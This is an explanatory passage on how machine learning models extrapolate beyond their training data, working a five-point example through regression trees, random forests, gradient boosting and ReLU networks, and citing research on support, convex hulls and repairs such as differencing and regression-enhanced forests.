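# How machine learning models behave in regions without training data

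## What a region without training data is

A machine learning model is a function that a computer program has fitted to examples. It returns an output for any input of the right format, even one unlike any of those examples. Suppose the examples give an outcome y of 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 at the inputs x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model fitted to them also returns an output at x = 8, although no example shows what y should be there.

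Most people recognise the squares and answer 64, but other curves pass through the same five points. One follows the squares up to x = 4 and then stays level at 16. It would be the better guess for a quantity that saturates, such as the effect of a rising drug dose. There are infinitely many others. The product x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4) is zero at all five inputs, so adding any multiple of it to x² leaves the fit perfect. At x = 8 the product is 6,720, so adding 1/6,720 of it changes the answer from 64 to 65, subtracting 1/140 of it changes the answer to 16, and some multiple gives any other number. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) state this generally in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*. They write that if the set of permitted functions contains every function, some member fits the training data exactly and takes arbitrarily large values elsewhere.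 They conclude that extrapolation is ill-posed unless that set is restricted.

So the five points give no reason to prefer one curve, and a model's output at x = 8 comes from its **inductive bias**, the preferences in the model and its training that decide its answer where the data do not. A preference for the polynomial of lowest degree gives 64. Models such as random forests, neural networks and Gaussian processes have other preferences and return other numbers. The training procedure matters as well as the form of the model. A large neural network can approximate almost any function, but *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that lowers a network's error, constrains which function results.

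### Training error and training support

An input may consist of one number, as here, or of thousands. Each number is a feature, which statisticians also call a covariate or predictor. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) set out the usual framework in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*. A random process, the training distribution, generates pairs of input and outcome. A **loss** function measures the gap between a prediction and the true outcome, most often as the squared difference. **Training** means searching a family of functions for the one with the smallest training error, which is the average loss on the examples.

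On the five points, x² has a training error of 0. A model that always returned the mean outcome, 6, would have a training error of (36 + 25 + 4 + 9 + 100)/5 = 34.8, so training would select x² over it. Training would not select x² over the curve that levels off, which also has an error of 0, because x = 8 contributes nothing to the sum. Users care about a different average, the expected loss over the inputs the model will receive in use. The theorems that connect the two averages typically assume that those inputs come from the training distribution.

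The **training support** is the set of inputs that the process generating the training data can produce. Formally, an input belongs to the support if every open set around it has positive probability (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*). **Density**, the probability per unit of length, area or volume near an input, measures the degree of support. Both matter in practice, because an input can be in the support and still be very unlikely to appear in the training data. For example, a normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so its support includes every input, yet 1,000 draws contain on average only about 0.06 values more than four standard deviations from the mean. An **unsupported region** is therefore a part of the input space with no training data or almost none.

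Suppose the process behind the five points only produces inputs from 0 to 4. Then x = 8 lies outside the support, and collecting more data from the same process would not help. The probability of an input and an outcome occurring together is the probability of the input times the probability of the outcome given that input. If the input has probability zero, the product is zero whatever the second factor is. Two worlds could therefore have completely different outcomes at x = 8 and still generate the same training data, in any quantity. Chen and Xia prove a corresponding lemma, that the average of a conditional probability over inputs that partly fall outside the support is arbitrary. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) builds its definitions on the same fact. It defines **interpolation** as inference about the relation at inputs inside the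 support, which ordinary assumptions such as smoothness make feasible. **Extrapolation** is inference at inputs outside the support, which is impossible without a further assumption about how the relation continues.

Analysts rarely know the support, and it is hard to estimate when there are several features. If the five inputs in the example had been drawn uniformly from 0 to 10, x = 8 would be an ordinary input, even though all five fell at 4 or below. The chance of that is about 1%. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, therefore prefer to define extrapolation relative to the observed sample. A new input can fall outside the range of the earlier ones even when the distribution has not changed. For a continuous feature, the next draw lies outside the range of n earlier draws with probability 2/(n + 1), which is one in three after five draws and about one in 500 after a thousand.

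The other common cause is a change in which inputs occur. Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs differs between training and use, but the distribution of outcomes given the input stays the same. In symbols, p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x) but p_train(y | x) = p_test(y | x). *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) traces this notion to Shimodaira's 2000 work. Under concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes, so the same input now goes with a different outcome.

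Covariate shift can occur within the support of the training data. If users of the five-point model ask mostly about threes and fours, Shimodaira's remedy applies, which is to weight each training example by the ratio of its density in use to its density in training. At x = 8 the training density is zero and there is no example to weight, which is why Buriticá and Engelke do not count such methods as extrapolation in the strict sense. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that learned to recognise dogs from photographs and then receives drawings of dogs. This is closer to the x = 8 case. Here even the distinction between the two shifts becomes unclear, because one cannot measure whether the relation at x = 8 has stayed the same if the training process never fixed a relation there. Chen and Xia avoid this problem by pairing new inputs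 with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and comparing the outcomes across each pair.

### Edges, gaps and missing combinations

The input x = 8 lies beyond the range of its feature in the training data. This kind of unsupported region is the easiest to notice, because you can find it by comparing the input with the smallest and largest training values. Such inputs are routine in climate work, where analysts fit a model to present weather and apply it to projections of a warmer future. According to Buriticá and Engelke, studies of insurance losses and fire risk often hold the prediction constant above the largest training observation or leave out the points beyond it.

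A gap inside the range passes that check. If the examples at x = 1, 2 and 3 are deleted, the range still runs from 0 to 4, but a straight line between the two remaining points gives 8 at x = 2, where the square is 4. Valdenegro-Toro describes such gaps in a set of cat and dog pictures that lacks certain breeds. *Everything all at once* (2025), on mixtures of environmental exposures, notes that analysts usually find predictions in a gap more palatable than predictions outside the range, even where the data offer poor support or none. This preference assumes that the outcome varies slowly across the gap. Without that assumption, the data in principle constrain the prediction at x = 2 no more than the one at x = 8, because any multiple of x(x − 4) can be added to a model without changing its predictions at the two remaining points.

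With two or more features, a combination of values can also be missing from the training data even though each value appears there separately. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) describes a simulation with 1,000 training points that included positive values of each of two features but no point where both were positive. The random forest trained on them still produced predictions for that empty quadrant, and the predictions rose with the first feature although no data there supported a trend.

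Some combinations of inputs are missing from the training data because they cannot exist. LDL cholesterol is one component of total cholesterol, so no patient has high LDL and low total cholesterol. If a tool lets users vary each input separately across its observed range, they can still select that combination and get a prediction for it, as happened in a case in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (2022).

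*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) studies training data in which only one feature at a time is active, such as responses to single drugs, when the aim is to predict the effect of several drugs together. Let the response be a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two doses and c measures how much the drugs strengthen or weaken each other. If every patient received only one drug, x₁x₂ is zero in every record, so all values of c fit equally well. The paper's method can recover such interactions only by assuming a particular structure for the response and its noise.

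The number of missing combinations also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with five levels each make 9,765,625 combinations, so a million examples could cover at most about a tenth of them. Checking each feature separately would not reveal the gaps.

### Unfamiliar inputs and record outcomes

The word extrapolation also has a second meaning, which is easily confused with the one above. Wang and King (2023), in *Extrapolation is Not the Same as Interpolation*, distinguish the two in drug-activity modelling, where a model uses a numerical description of a molecule's structure to predict how strongly it acts. Extrapolation can mean that the description lies outside the domain defined by the training molecules, or that the activity is higher than that of any training molecule. Drug designers want both, because unfamiliar structures may be patentable and more active molecules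 make better drugs.

An unfamiliar input and a record outcome can each occur without the other. If the squares continue, the unfamiliar input x = 8 gives a record outcome of 64, but if the curve levels off, it gives 16, which only equals the previous maximum. If the measurements are noisy, another reading at x = 4 could be 18, a record at a well-covered input.

Engelke and colleagues treat extreme inputs and extreme outcomes as separate problems for the same reason. One example of an extreme outcome is the value that only one reading in a thousand exceeds at a given input. If there are a hundred readings at that input, all of them fall below that value about nine times in ten.

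Wang and King trained models to predict which of two molecules is more active, then used the predictions to rank molecules. They tested this on 1,436 data sets from ChEMBL, a public database of molecular activities. For each of three learning methods, it identified the molecules more active than any in training at least as well as ordinary regression in over 99% of cases. The test molecules were random tenths of the same data sets, so the result applies to activity above the training range and is little evidence about unfamiliar structures.

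### Support and convex hull

Many authors define extrapolation by geometry instead of by support. The **convex hull** of a set of points is the set of all their convex combinations, which are weighted averages with non-negative weights that add up to 1. It is the smallest convex set containing the points, and is an interval in one dimension, a polygon in two and a polyhedron in three. The hull of the five inputs is the interval from 0 to 4. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) cites King and Zeng's 2006 definition of extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training data, and suggests low density of training points as an alternative criterion.

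*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) distinguishes extrapolation from hyperpolation. If the weights may also be negative or greater than 1, as long as they still add up to 1, they can reach x = 8 (2 × 4 − 1 × 0), and a prediction there is extrapolation. If someone had taken all five measurements at 20 °C, no such weights would reach 30 °C. A prediction at 30 °C would be hyperpolation, because temperature never varied in the data.

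*Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) compares the definitions by support and by hull and notes that they are not completely compatible. A point can be inside the hull but outside the support, or the reverse. If patients received up to one unit of drug A or up to one unit of drug B, but never both, the hull of these doses is a triangle that includes 0.3 units of each drug, a combination nobody took. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) considers data that lie almost entirely on a circle, with a small share ε of the probability inside it. The hull of any finite sample is then a polygon that meets the circle only at its corners, so it covers at most a share ε of new points, however many examples there are. Nearly every new point therefore counts as extrapolation by the hull definition,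 although it lies on the circle between close neighbours.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the convex hull of a realistic data set. For example, if a data set has 1,000 examples with 1,000 independent features, a new input has a 999/1,001 chance, or 99.8%, of falling within the observed range on any one feature. The chance that it does so on all 1,000 features is about 13.5%. The chance that it falls inside the hull is even lower, because the hull is only part of the box that these ranges form.

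Their formal basis is a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points spread uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. That threshold is about 51 points at d = 20 and about 11 trillion at d = 100. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the extreme case of more dimensions than examples, where the hull has no volume and a new point will almost never lie in it.

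New points can fall outside the hull of the training data even when the data occupy a far simpler shape than their number of dimensions suggests, as photographs may. Balestriero and colleagues simulated data on a one-dimensional curve that winds through a high-dimensional space. The number of examples needed to keep new points inside the hull grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole curve. They also tested three standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet, describing each picture by the 512 numbers that a trained image network computes from it. When they used ten of those numbers, 90 to 95% of the test images lay in the hull of the training images. When they used thirty, 14% did for MNIST, 1% for ImageNet and none for CIFAR.

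Networks classify many such images as well as people do or better, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is of little use for predicting whether a model will generalise. If nearly every input lies outside the hull, being outside cannot distinguish the inputs on which a model fails. A model can also fail inside the hull, as the drug triangle shows. The finding does not show that models are reliable in unsupported regions, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images. They were outside the hull but very probably well within the support.

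Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes that networks extrapolate even in the geometric sense. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then compressed the 128 activations of the last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the original accuracy, and in that compressed space the great majority of test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

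Balestriero and colleagues had already raised a problem with such compressions that applies to this argument. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular techniques. In the resulting pictures, many corners appeared to be surrounded by the rest. Whether a point is inside the hull therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. Support depends less on this choice, because a continuous and reversible change of coordinates carries the support along with the data.

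The two papers agree on the practical question. When Bonnasse-Gahot compressed each image to 16 numbers instead, about half of the test images fell outside the hull, so he could compare them directly with those inside. He predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly from whether it was in the hull and how far it was from the nearest training example. Distance was the main predictor, and the effect of hull membership was inconsistent across networks and data sets. The networks more often misclassified images far from any training example, even inside the hull, and usually classified images close to one correctly, even outside it. For some measures of distance, this pattern did not hold in the weakest networks, those without convolutional layers on CIFAR-10.

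## Tree ensembles repeat the value at the edge

Models built from decision trees are among the most widely used for tabular data, and their predictions outside the training data are simple enough to work out by hand. A **regression tree** divides the input space into cells through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether x is greater than 2.5. In each cell it predicts the mean outcome of the training examples that fall there. The usual algorithm for building the tree tries every feature and every threshold between neighbouring training values. It keeps the split that leaves the smallest sum of squared differences between the outcomes and their cell means, then splits each part in the same way. It stops when every cell holds a single example, or earlier if the user sets a maximum depth or a minimum cell size.

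For the five points, the sum of squared errors is 174 before any split. Splitting at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 reduces it to 129, 73.2, 33.2 or 49 respectively, so the tree splits first at 2.5. If it stopped there, it would predict 1.7 below the threshold and 12.5 above it. A fully grown tree also splits at 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5, leaving each point in its own cell. Any x above 3.5 falls in the same cell as the point at x = 4, so the tree predicts 16 at both x = 8 and x = 800.

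More splits would not give that cell a right boundary. A threshold at x = 5 would put all five examples on one side and none on the other, so it could not reduce the sum. Thresholds always lie between training values, so the outermost cells extend indefinitely. The same rule applies in gaps. If the examples at x = 1, 2 and 3 are missing, the only possible threshold is x = 2, the midpoint between the two remaining points, and the prediction jumps there from 0 to 16.

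*Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (freerangestats.info, 2016) shows how large the error can become on a straight-line trend. The training data followed y = 3 + 0.3x plus noise, for x from about 1 to 100. A single tree predicted 31 for every x above 84, although the line reaches 48 at x = 150. Predictions from a random forest and XGBoost, a boosting program, also stayed level, while those from linear regression and a small neural network kept rising. The *Decision Trees* page in the documentation for scikit-learn, the most common Python library for such models, lists this among the method's disadvantages, describing trees as "not good at extrapolation".

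When a model has several features, its prediction is constant only along the feature that is outside its training range. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, predicted hard-drive failures from the age and model of the drive and the calendar year. Their trees treat later years like the last years in the training data. A forecast for 2030 would therefore reflect the conditions of the mid-2020s but still change with the drive's age.

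### Averaging over resampled data

A fully grown tree reproduces the noise in its training examples. A **random forest**, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, reduces this problem by averaging many trees. Each tree learns from a bootstrap sample, n examples drawn at random with replacement from the n training examples, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. At each split, the algorithm also considers only a random subset of the features, which makes the trees less alike. The five-point example has only one feature, so its trees differ only through their bootstrap samples.

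For x = 4 and above, each fully grown tree predicts the outcome of the largest input in its own bootstrap sample. The chance that all five draws are at or below x = k is ((k + 1)/5)⁵, because k + 1 of the five points are at or below k. Subtracting the same formula's value for k − 1 gives the chance that x = k is the largest input drawn.

| Largest input in the sample | Probability | Tree's prediction for x ≥ 4 |
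|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6723 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.2499 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.0675 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0 |

A forest with very many trees predicts the probability-weighted mean, 13.3. It predicts this even at x = 4, where the training outcome is 16, because about a third of the trees were trained without that example. The standard deviation between trees is 4.1. Each tree's prediction is constant beyond x = 4, so this spread is the same at x = 8 and x = 800 and does not indicate how far an input is from the data.

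With a single feature and more data, the probability that a tree's prediction beyond the range comes from the example with the largest input settles at about 63%, compared with 23% for the next largest and 9% for the third. These three examples therefore carry about 95% of the weight in the forecast, however large the data set is. If their outcomes happen to be too high, every prediction beyond the range is too high as well. Larger cells would average over more examples, but the predictions would then reflect data further from the edge.

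Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019) explain in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* that a forest's prediction is a weighted average of the training outcomes, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The prediction therefore cannot be lower than the smallest training outcome or higher than the largest. In the example above, the weights at x = 8 are the probabilities in the table.

This limit matters for quantities with a trend. Zhang and colleagues forecast corn yields in Iowa counties, where better seed and technology have raised yields over the decades. A forest cannot forecast a yield above the highest in its training data, and some years were also hotter and drier than any in that data. The forest's typical error for 2015 (the root mean square error) was slightly more than 10% above that of ordinary linear regression.

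### Boosting and missing combinations

**Gradient boosting** adds trees one at a time instead of averaging independent ones. Under squared loss, each new tree learns to predict the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the current predictions. The algorithm multiplies the new tree's output by a fraction called the learning rate, adds the result to the model, and computes new residuals. As *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) explains, the desired correction is defined only at the training points, and the tree extends it to other inputs. With one feature, every tree splits between training values, so the boosted model predicts the same value at x = 8 as at x = 4. That value approaches 16 as the training error falls to zero.

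With two features, boosted trees can give a different answer from a single tree. Suppose there are three training examples, with outcome 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1). These could be patients who took neither of two drugs, only drug A, or only drug B. The model must then predict the outcome at (1, 1), for a patient who took both.

A single tree first splits on one of the features, say drug A. The cell for patients who took A contains only the example (1, 0), so no further split is possible, and the tree predicts 1 whether or not the patient also took B. Splitting on B first gives the same result. In a forest of fully grown trees that consider both features at every split, one bootstrap sample in 27 consists of (0, 0) drawn three times, and a tree trained on it predicts 0. Trees trained on any other sample predict 1, so the forest predicts 26/27, or about 0.96.

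Now suppose the model boosts trees with only one split each. For simplicity, let it start from 0 and add each tree in full.

- The first tree splits on drug A. It predicts 0.5, the mean of 0 and 1, for patients without A, and 1 for patients with A. The prediction at (1, 1) is 1.
- The residuals are now −0.5 at (0, 0), 0 at (1, 0) and 0.5 at (0, 1). The second tree splits on drug B, and adds −0.25 for patients without B and 0.5 for patients with B. The prediction at (1, 1) rises to 1.5.
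- The third tree splits on A again and raises it to 1.75. The fourth splits on B and raises it to 1.875.

Each tree halves the prediction's remaining distance to 2. The prediction approaches 2 because a one-split tree uses a single feature, so the sum of such trees is a function of drug A plus a function of drug B. Each drug alone raises the outcome by 1, and a sum of this form must add the two effects.

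The boosted prediction of 2 is higher than any training outcome, so the bound for forests does not apply to boosting. In *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles*, Vu and Watson (2026) write both kinds of model as weighted sums of the training outcomes and show that they differ only in the weights. A forest gives weight to examples that share a cell with the new input. In boosting, each tree averages residuals, which subtract the previous prediction from the outcome, so some examples can get a negative weight. At (1, 1), the weights approach 1 for each single-drug patient and −1 for the patient who took neither drug.

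The data cannot show whether 1 or 2 is the better prediction. In the previous section's formula, where c measures how much two drugs strengthen or weaken each other, the single tree corresponds to c = −1 and the boosted one-split trees to c = 0. Boosted trees with two levels of splits fit the three examples just as well and predict 1. The prediction therefore depends on the depth of the trees, which analysts usually choose by cross-validation, training on part of the data and measuring the error on the rest. If no example contains both drugs, cross-validation cannot measure the error for patients who take both.

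### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to remove the trend before training. Martínez and Frías (2026), in *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, forecast each value of a series from the values before it. In a rising series, the latest values always fall into the top cell, and in one of their examples the tree predicted 18 for eight steps in a row. With differencing, the tree learns the change from one value to the next, and the forecaster adds the predicted changes to the last observed value. If the five points are successive values of a series, the changes are 1, 3, 5 and 7. A fully grown tree predicts a change of 7 at every future step, which gives 16 + 4 × 7 = 44 at x = 8. Differencing a second time gives a constant 2, and the forecast becomes 64.

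Martínez and Frías tested several such methods on 23,000 yearly series from the M4 forecasting competition. In about 76% of these series, the values to forecast fell outside the historical range. They divided each error by the average error, within the history, of a naive forecast that repeats the previous year's value. A plain tree had a mean error of 7.90 on this scale, and differencing reduced it to 4.02. Subtracting the mean of the five latest values from the inputs and the target, then adding it back to the forecast, worked best, with an error of 3.39. Dividing by that mean instead, which suits exponential growth, gave 4.56. A random forest with the subtraction method reached 3.17, slightly better than two standard statistical methods, exponential smoothing (3.44) and ARIMA (3.40).

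These gains are large, but all the methods assume that the past trend continues. They can also do badly on some series. Differencing had a much better median error than mean error, which suggests that a few of its forecasts were very poor.

*Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) uses boosted trees to predict the parameters of a forecasting model instead of the outcome. The parameters stay within the range learned in training, but the forecasts can go beyond the range of outcomes in the training data.

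Another repair replaces the mean in each cell with a linear model. If the top cell of the five-point tree contains x = 3 and x = 4, the line through them has a slope of 7 and gives 44 at x = 8. The approach goes back to a 1979 algorithm by Jerome Friedman. *Linear Aggregation in Tree-based Estimators* (2019) fits a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large slopes, in every cell and chooses splits that suit these regressions. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) combines linear models in the cells with randomised thresholds in a forest intended for extrapolation.

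A slope fitted within one cell of a tree may rest on very few examples. Loh, Chen and Zheng (2007), in *Extrapolation Errors in Linear Model Trees*, fitted polynomial curves in the cells of a tree that predicted professors' salaries at 694 American colleges. In one cell, two colleges essentially determined a steep upward turn of the curve. Extrapolation is also more frequent in linear model trees, because an input can lie inside the range of the whole data set but outside the range of its cell. Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT*, compared six methods on 20 data sets. On one of them, with 372 examples and 105 features, Friedman's algorithm had 116 times the mean squared error of the best method. They traced the failure to a test example outside the range of the training examples in its cell.

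Loh and colleagues proposed four safeguards. The first three limit the prediction to the range of outcomes in the cell, that range widened by 10% on each side, or the range in the whole training set. The fourth moves the input to the nearest edge of the cell's data before applying the linear model, and Raymaekers and colleagues use it in their PILOT algorithm. On 52 real data sets, truncation increased the mean squared error by one or two per cent at worst, and reduced it considerably for some types of model, especially those with cubic curves.

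Loh and colleagues also proved that, when the true relation is linear, the harm from truncation vanishes as the training set grows. But the proof assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it does not cover inputs like x = 8. There the four safeguards change the linear cell's prediction from 44 to 16, 16.7, 16 and 16, which is practically the flat continuation again. A tree with linear cells and these safeguards may fit better where there is training data, but it hardly extrapolates.

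The **regression-enhanced random forest** of Zhang and colleagues instead fits a lasso regression to the whole data set. This is a linear model with a penalty that shrinks the slopes and sets some of them to zero. The method then trains a forest on the residuals and adds the two predictions. Without a penalty, the line fitted to the five points is 4x − 2, which gives 30 at x = 8. The residuals are 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, and a forest of fully grown trees adds its edge value of about 0.95, for a total of about 31. Adding x² as a feature makes the regression fit the points exactly, and the prediction becomes 64. A very strong penalty sets the slope to zero, so the model becomes an ordinary forest and predicts 13.3.

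Zhang and colleagues tested the combined model on 1,030 samples of concrete. In one test, they trained it on mixes with less than two parts cement to one part water, then predicted the strength of mixes with a higher ratio. The combined model did far better than a plain forest in all four extrapolation tests. In simulations where the true relation was linear, the lasso alone did slightly better than the combined model.

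The method requires more computation, because the analyst must choose the penalty and two settings of the forest together. The search covered 100 penalties, three values of one setting and two of the other, or 600 combinations. A less obvious drawback is that cross-validation chooses the penalty from errors inside the data, where the forest can follow a trend without help from the line. In the concrete tests, the average penalty was 1.0 for the combined model and 0.08 for the lasso alone. A larger penalty generally means smaller slopes, so less of the trend continues beyond the data.

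### When a flat prediction is the better guess

None of these repairs is better in every case, because the outcome may stop changing beyond the training data. The table compares the predictions for the five points with the two continuations from the previous section, one that follows the squares (64 at x = 8) and one that stays level at 16.

| Method | Prediction at x = 8 | Error if the truth is 64 | Error if the truth is 16 |
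|---|---|---|---|
| Fully grown tree | 16 | 48 | 0 |
| Random forest | 13.3 | 50.7 | 2.7 |
| Regression-enhanced forest with a straight line | 31 | 33 | 15 |
| Tree on differences, or line through the last two points | 44 | 20 | 28 |
| Tree on second differences, or regression-enhanced forest with x² | 64 | 0 | 48 |

The tree's prediction of 16 is closer to the truth than the 44 from the line through the last two points whenever the true value is below 30. Continuing the line also gets riskier with distance. At x = 800 the line predicts 5,588, and any error in its slope is multiplied by almost 800, while the flat prediction is wrong only by as much as the outcome has changed since x = 4.

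A flat continuation also suits bounded outcomes, because a linear trend can continue past the bounds. In *Difference between linear model and tree-based regressor*, a message on the scikit-learn mailing list, Olivier (2018) lists predictions that linear models can produce and trees avoid, such as negative ages, fractions above 100% and ratings of six stars out of five. Loh and colleagues make the same point about salaries, which cannot be negative or arbitrarily high.

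*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* compared boosted trees with neural networks on standard tabular data, using test sets with a growing share of the inputs furthest from the centre of the data. The boosted trees were more accurate from the start, and their lead grew as that share increased. The proposed explanation is that each tree's weights on the training residuals lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for any input, whereas a neural network's corresponding weights have no upper limit. But these inputs came from the same data sets as the training examples, so the result concerns sparse regions more than empty ones.

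Buriticá and Engelke ran simulations in which the inputs shifted between training and use. Their method, progression, uses a forest's fit within the range of the training data and extends it beyond the edge with a simple relation estimated near the edge on a transformed scale. It predicted better than ordinary forests and better than local linear forests, which fit a linear model around each new input and so extrapolate in a straight line.

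In solar power forecasting, a tree ensemble's flat prediction can be right or wrong. The inverter, which converts a plant's current for the grid, limits the output, so a flat forecast can be correct on a day brighter than any in the training data. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (Khan, Bakht and colleagues, 2026) calls the inability to extrapolate the main weakness of tree ensembles in this field. One of its examples is a plant that its owner extends. The larger plant can produce more power than it ever did in the old records, and a forest trained on those records cannot predict the higher output.

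## Neural networks continue in straight lines or fall back to an average answer

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the **activation function**. A standard choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Beyond the edge of its data, a network of such units continues the slope it has there, unlike a tree, which repeats the value at the edge.

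Four ReLU units are enough to fit the five points exactly:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2) + 2·max(0, x − 3)

Each unit contributes zero up to its threshold and a rising line above it, so the graph consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks. The slope is 1 at first, then 3, 5 and 7. All four units are active above x = 3, so the slope stays at 7. At x = 8 the network predicts 8 + 14 + 12 + 10 = 44, which equals its prediction of 16 at x = 4 plus 7 × 4.

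Other ReLU networks fit the same points. One with a kink at x = 3.5 could have a slope of 5 before the kink and 9 after it, and would predict 52 at x = 8. With more examples of squares between 0 and 4, the slope at the edge would settle close to 8, the slope of x² at x = 4, and the prediction would be about 48. Adding still more data from that range would not bring a straight continuation to the correct value of 64.

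In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained such networks, with twelve units each, on x² between −3 and 3, using between 5 and 150 points. With more data, the error inside the range fell by a factor of about eight, but the number of kinks in use rose only from ten to twelve. The extra data mostly moved the kinks to better positions.

Far enough out in any direction, the output of a ReLU network follows a straight line, however many layers and features the network has. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains why. At any input, each unit is either active or inactive. For inputs with the same pattern of active units, every layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the network is a linear function plus a constant. These inputs form a region with flat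 sides, and n units allow at most 2ⁿ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

A straight path outwards from the origin cannot leave a region and return to it, because the regions are convex. This means that a region containing two points also contains the line between them. The path crosses a finite number of regions and then stays in the last one, where the output changes at a constant rate. The argument also covers convolutional layers, residual connections and max pooling, which are common in image networks.

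It does not determine how far out the last region begins. A unit max(0, x − 6) outputs 0 at all five examples. Its weights have no effect on the training error, so gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. The line could then bend again at x = 6, for reasons unrelated to the data.

### How soon the line begins

Xu and colleagues studied what happens close to the data. Their first theorem concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the **neural tangent kernel regime**. In this idealised setting, the hidden layer is infinitely wide, the random starting weights have a particular scale, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Training then gives the same result as kernel regression, which predicts from the training outcomes and a fixed measure of similarity between the new input and each training input.

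By the theorem, when an input at distance t from the origin, in any direction, moves further out by h, the change in the prediction approaches β × h as t grows. The slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The bound on the difference between the slope at distance t and β shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Counting regions would not prove this, because an infinitely wide network can have infinitely many. Wu and colleagues extended the result to fully connected networks with more than two layers.

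Real networks have finite width and finite steps, so Xu and colleagues also tested the claim by experiment. They trained networks with two or four layers on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions, in over 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each combination, they took about 100 predictions along each of 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the training region and extending ten times its range further out. They then fitted a straight line to the predictions in each direction. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of the results, although the paper's main text puts this as "always". For comparison, x² itself has an R² of about 0.96 between x = 1 and x = 11. The predictions of networks trained on curved functions therefore became almost straight as soon as they left the training region.

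As a result, they extrapolated the quadratic, cosine and square-root functions badly. Some networks correctly continued the absolute value function, which consists of two straight pieces that meet inside the range of the training data, while others with different settings did not.

By the second theorem, if the true relation is linear, a two-layer ReLU network in the same regime converges to it everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided the training support covers all directions. Formally, the support must contain a connected set that every ray from the origin meets, such as a cube or sphere around the origin. With d features, 2d examples are enough for exact extrapolation if they consist of d perpendicular vectors and their negatives.

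Linear regression needs less than this because it has only one slope per feature, so it can recover d slopes from d examples in independent directions. A ReLU network can have different slopes on opposite sides of the origin. Suppose a network without biases learns y = 2x from positive inputs only. Units with negative weights output 0 at every positive input, so training never changes them, and they alone determine the predictions at negative inputs.

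Xu and colleagues tested this condition by training networks on linear functions, with each feature between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10, and then testing them on inputs up to 50. The error was small when the training data covered all directions, and much larger when one feature was constant or some features were always positive. Centring each feature on its mean puts the origin among the data but does not fill in missing combinations of feature values. In the example of patients who took only one of two drugs, there would still be no data in the direction where both doses rise.

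These results suggest that a network can extrapolate a curve if its inputs already contain the curvature. With x² as its input, the five-point network only has to continue a straight line to reach 64, like the regression-enhanced forest with x². Xu and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies under gravity, with a network that predicted each body's next velocity. The network failed on masses and distances outside the training range when its inputs were only masses, positions and velocities. It did better when they added the gravitational term (mass divided by squared distance, pointing towards the other body), but they had to know the law of gravity to add it.

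Wu and colleagues instead changed the architecture by multiplying the outputs of units together. Beyond the training data, such networks continue as polynomials, with a degree up to the number of multiplied layers. Wu and colleagues also state that a network of degree two learns a quadratic target exactly from training points at 1 and −1 on each feature's axis. This can only hold for quadratics without products of different features, since those products are zero at all such points.

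### Other activation functions

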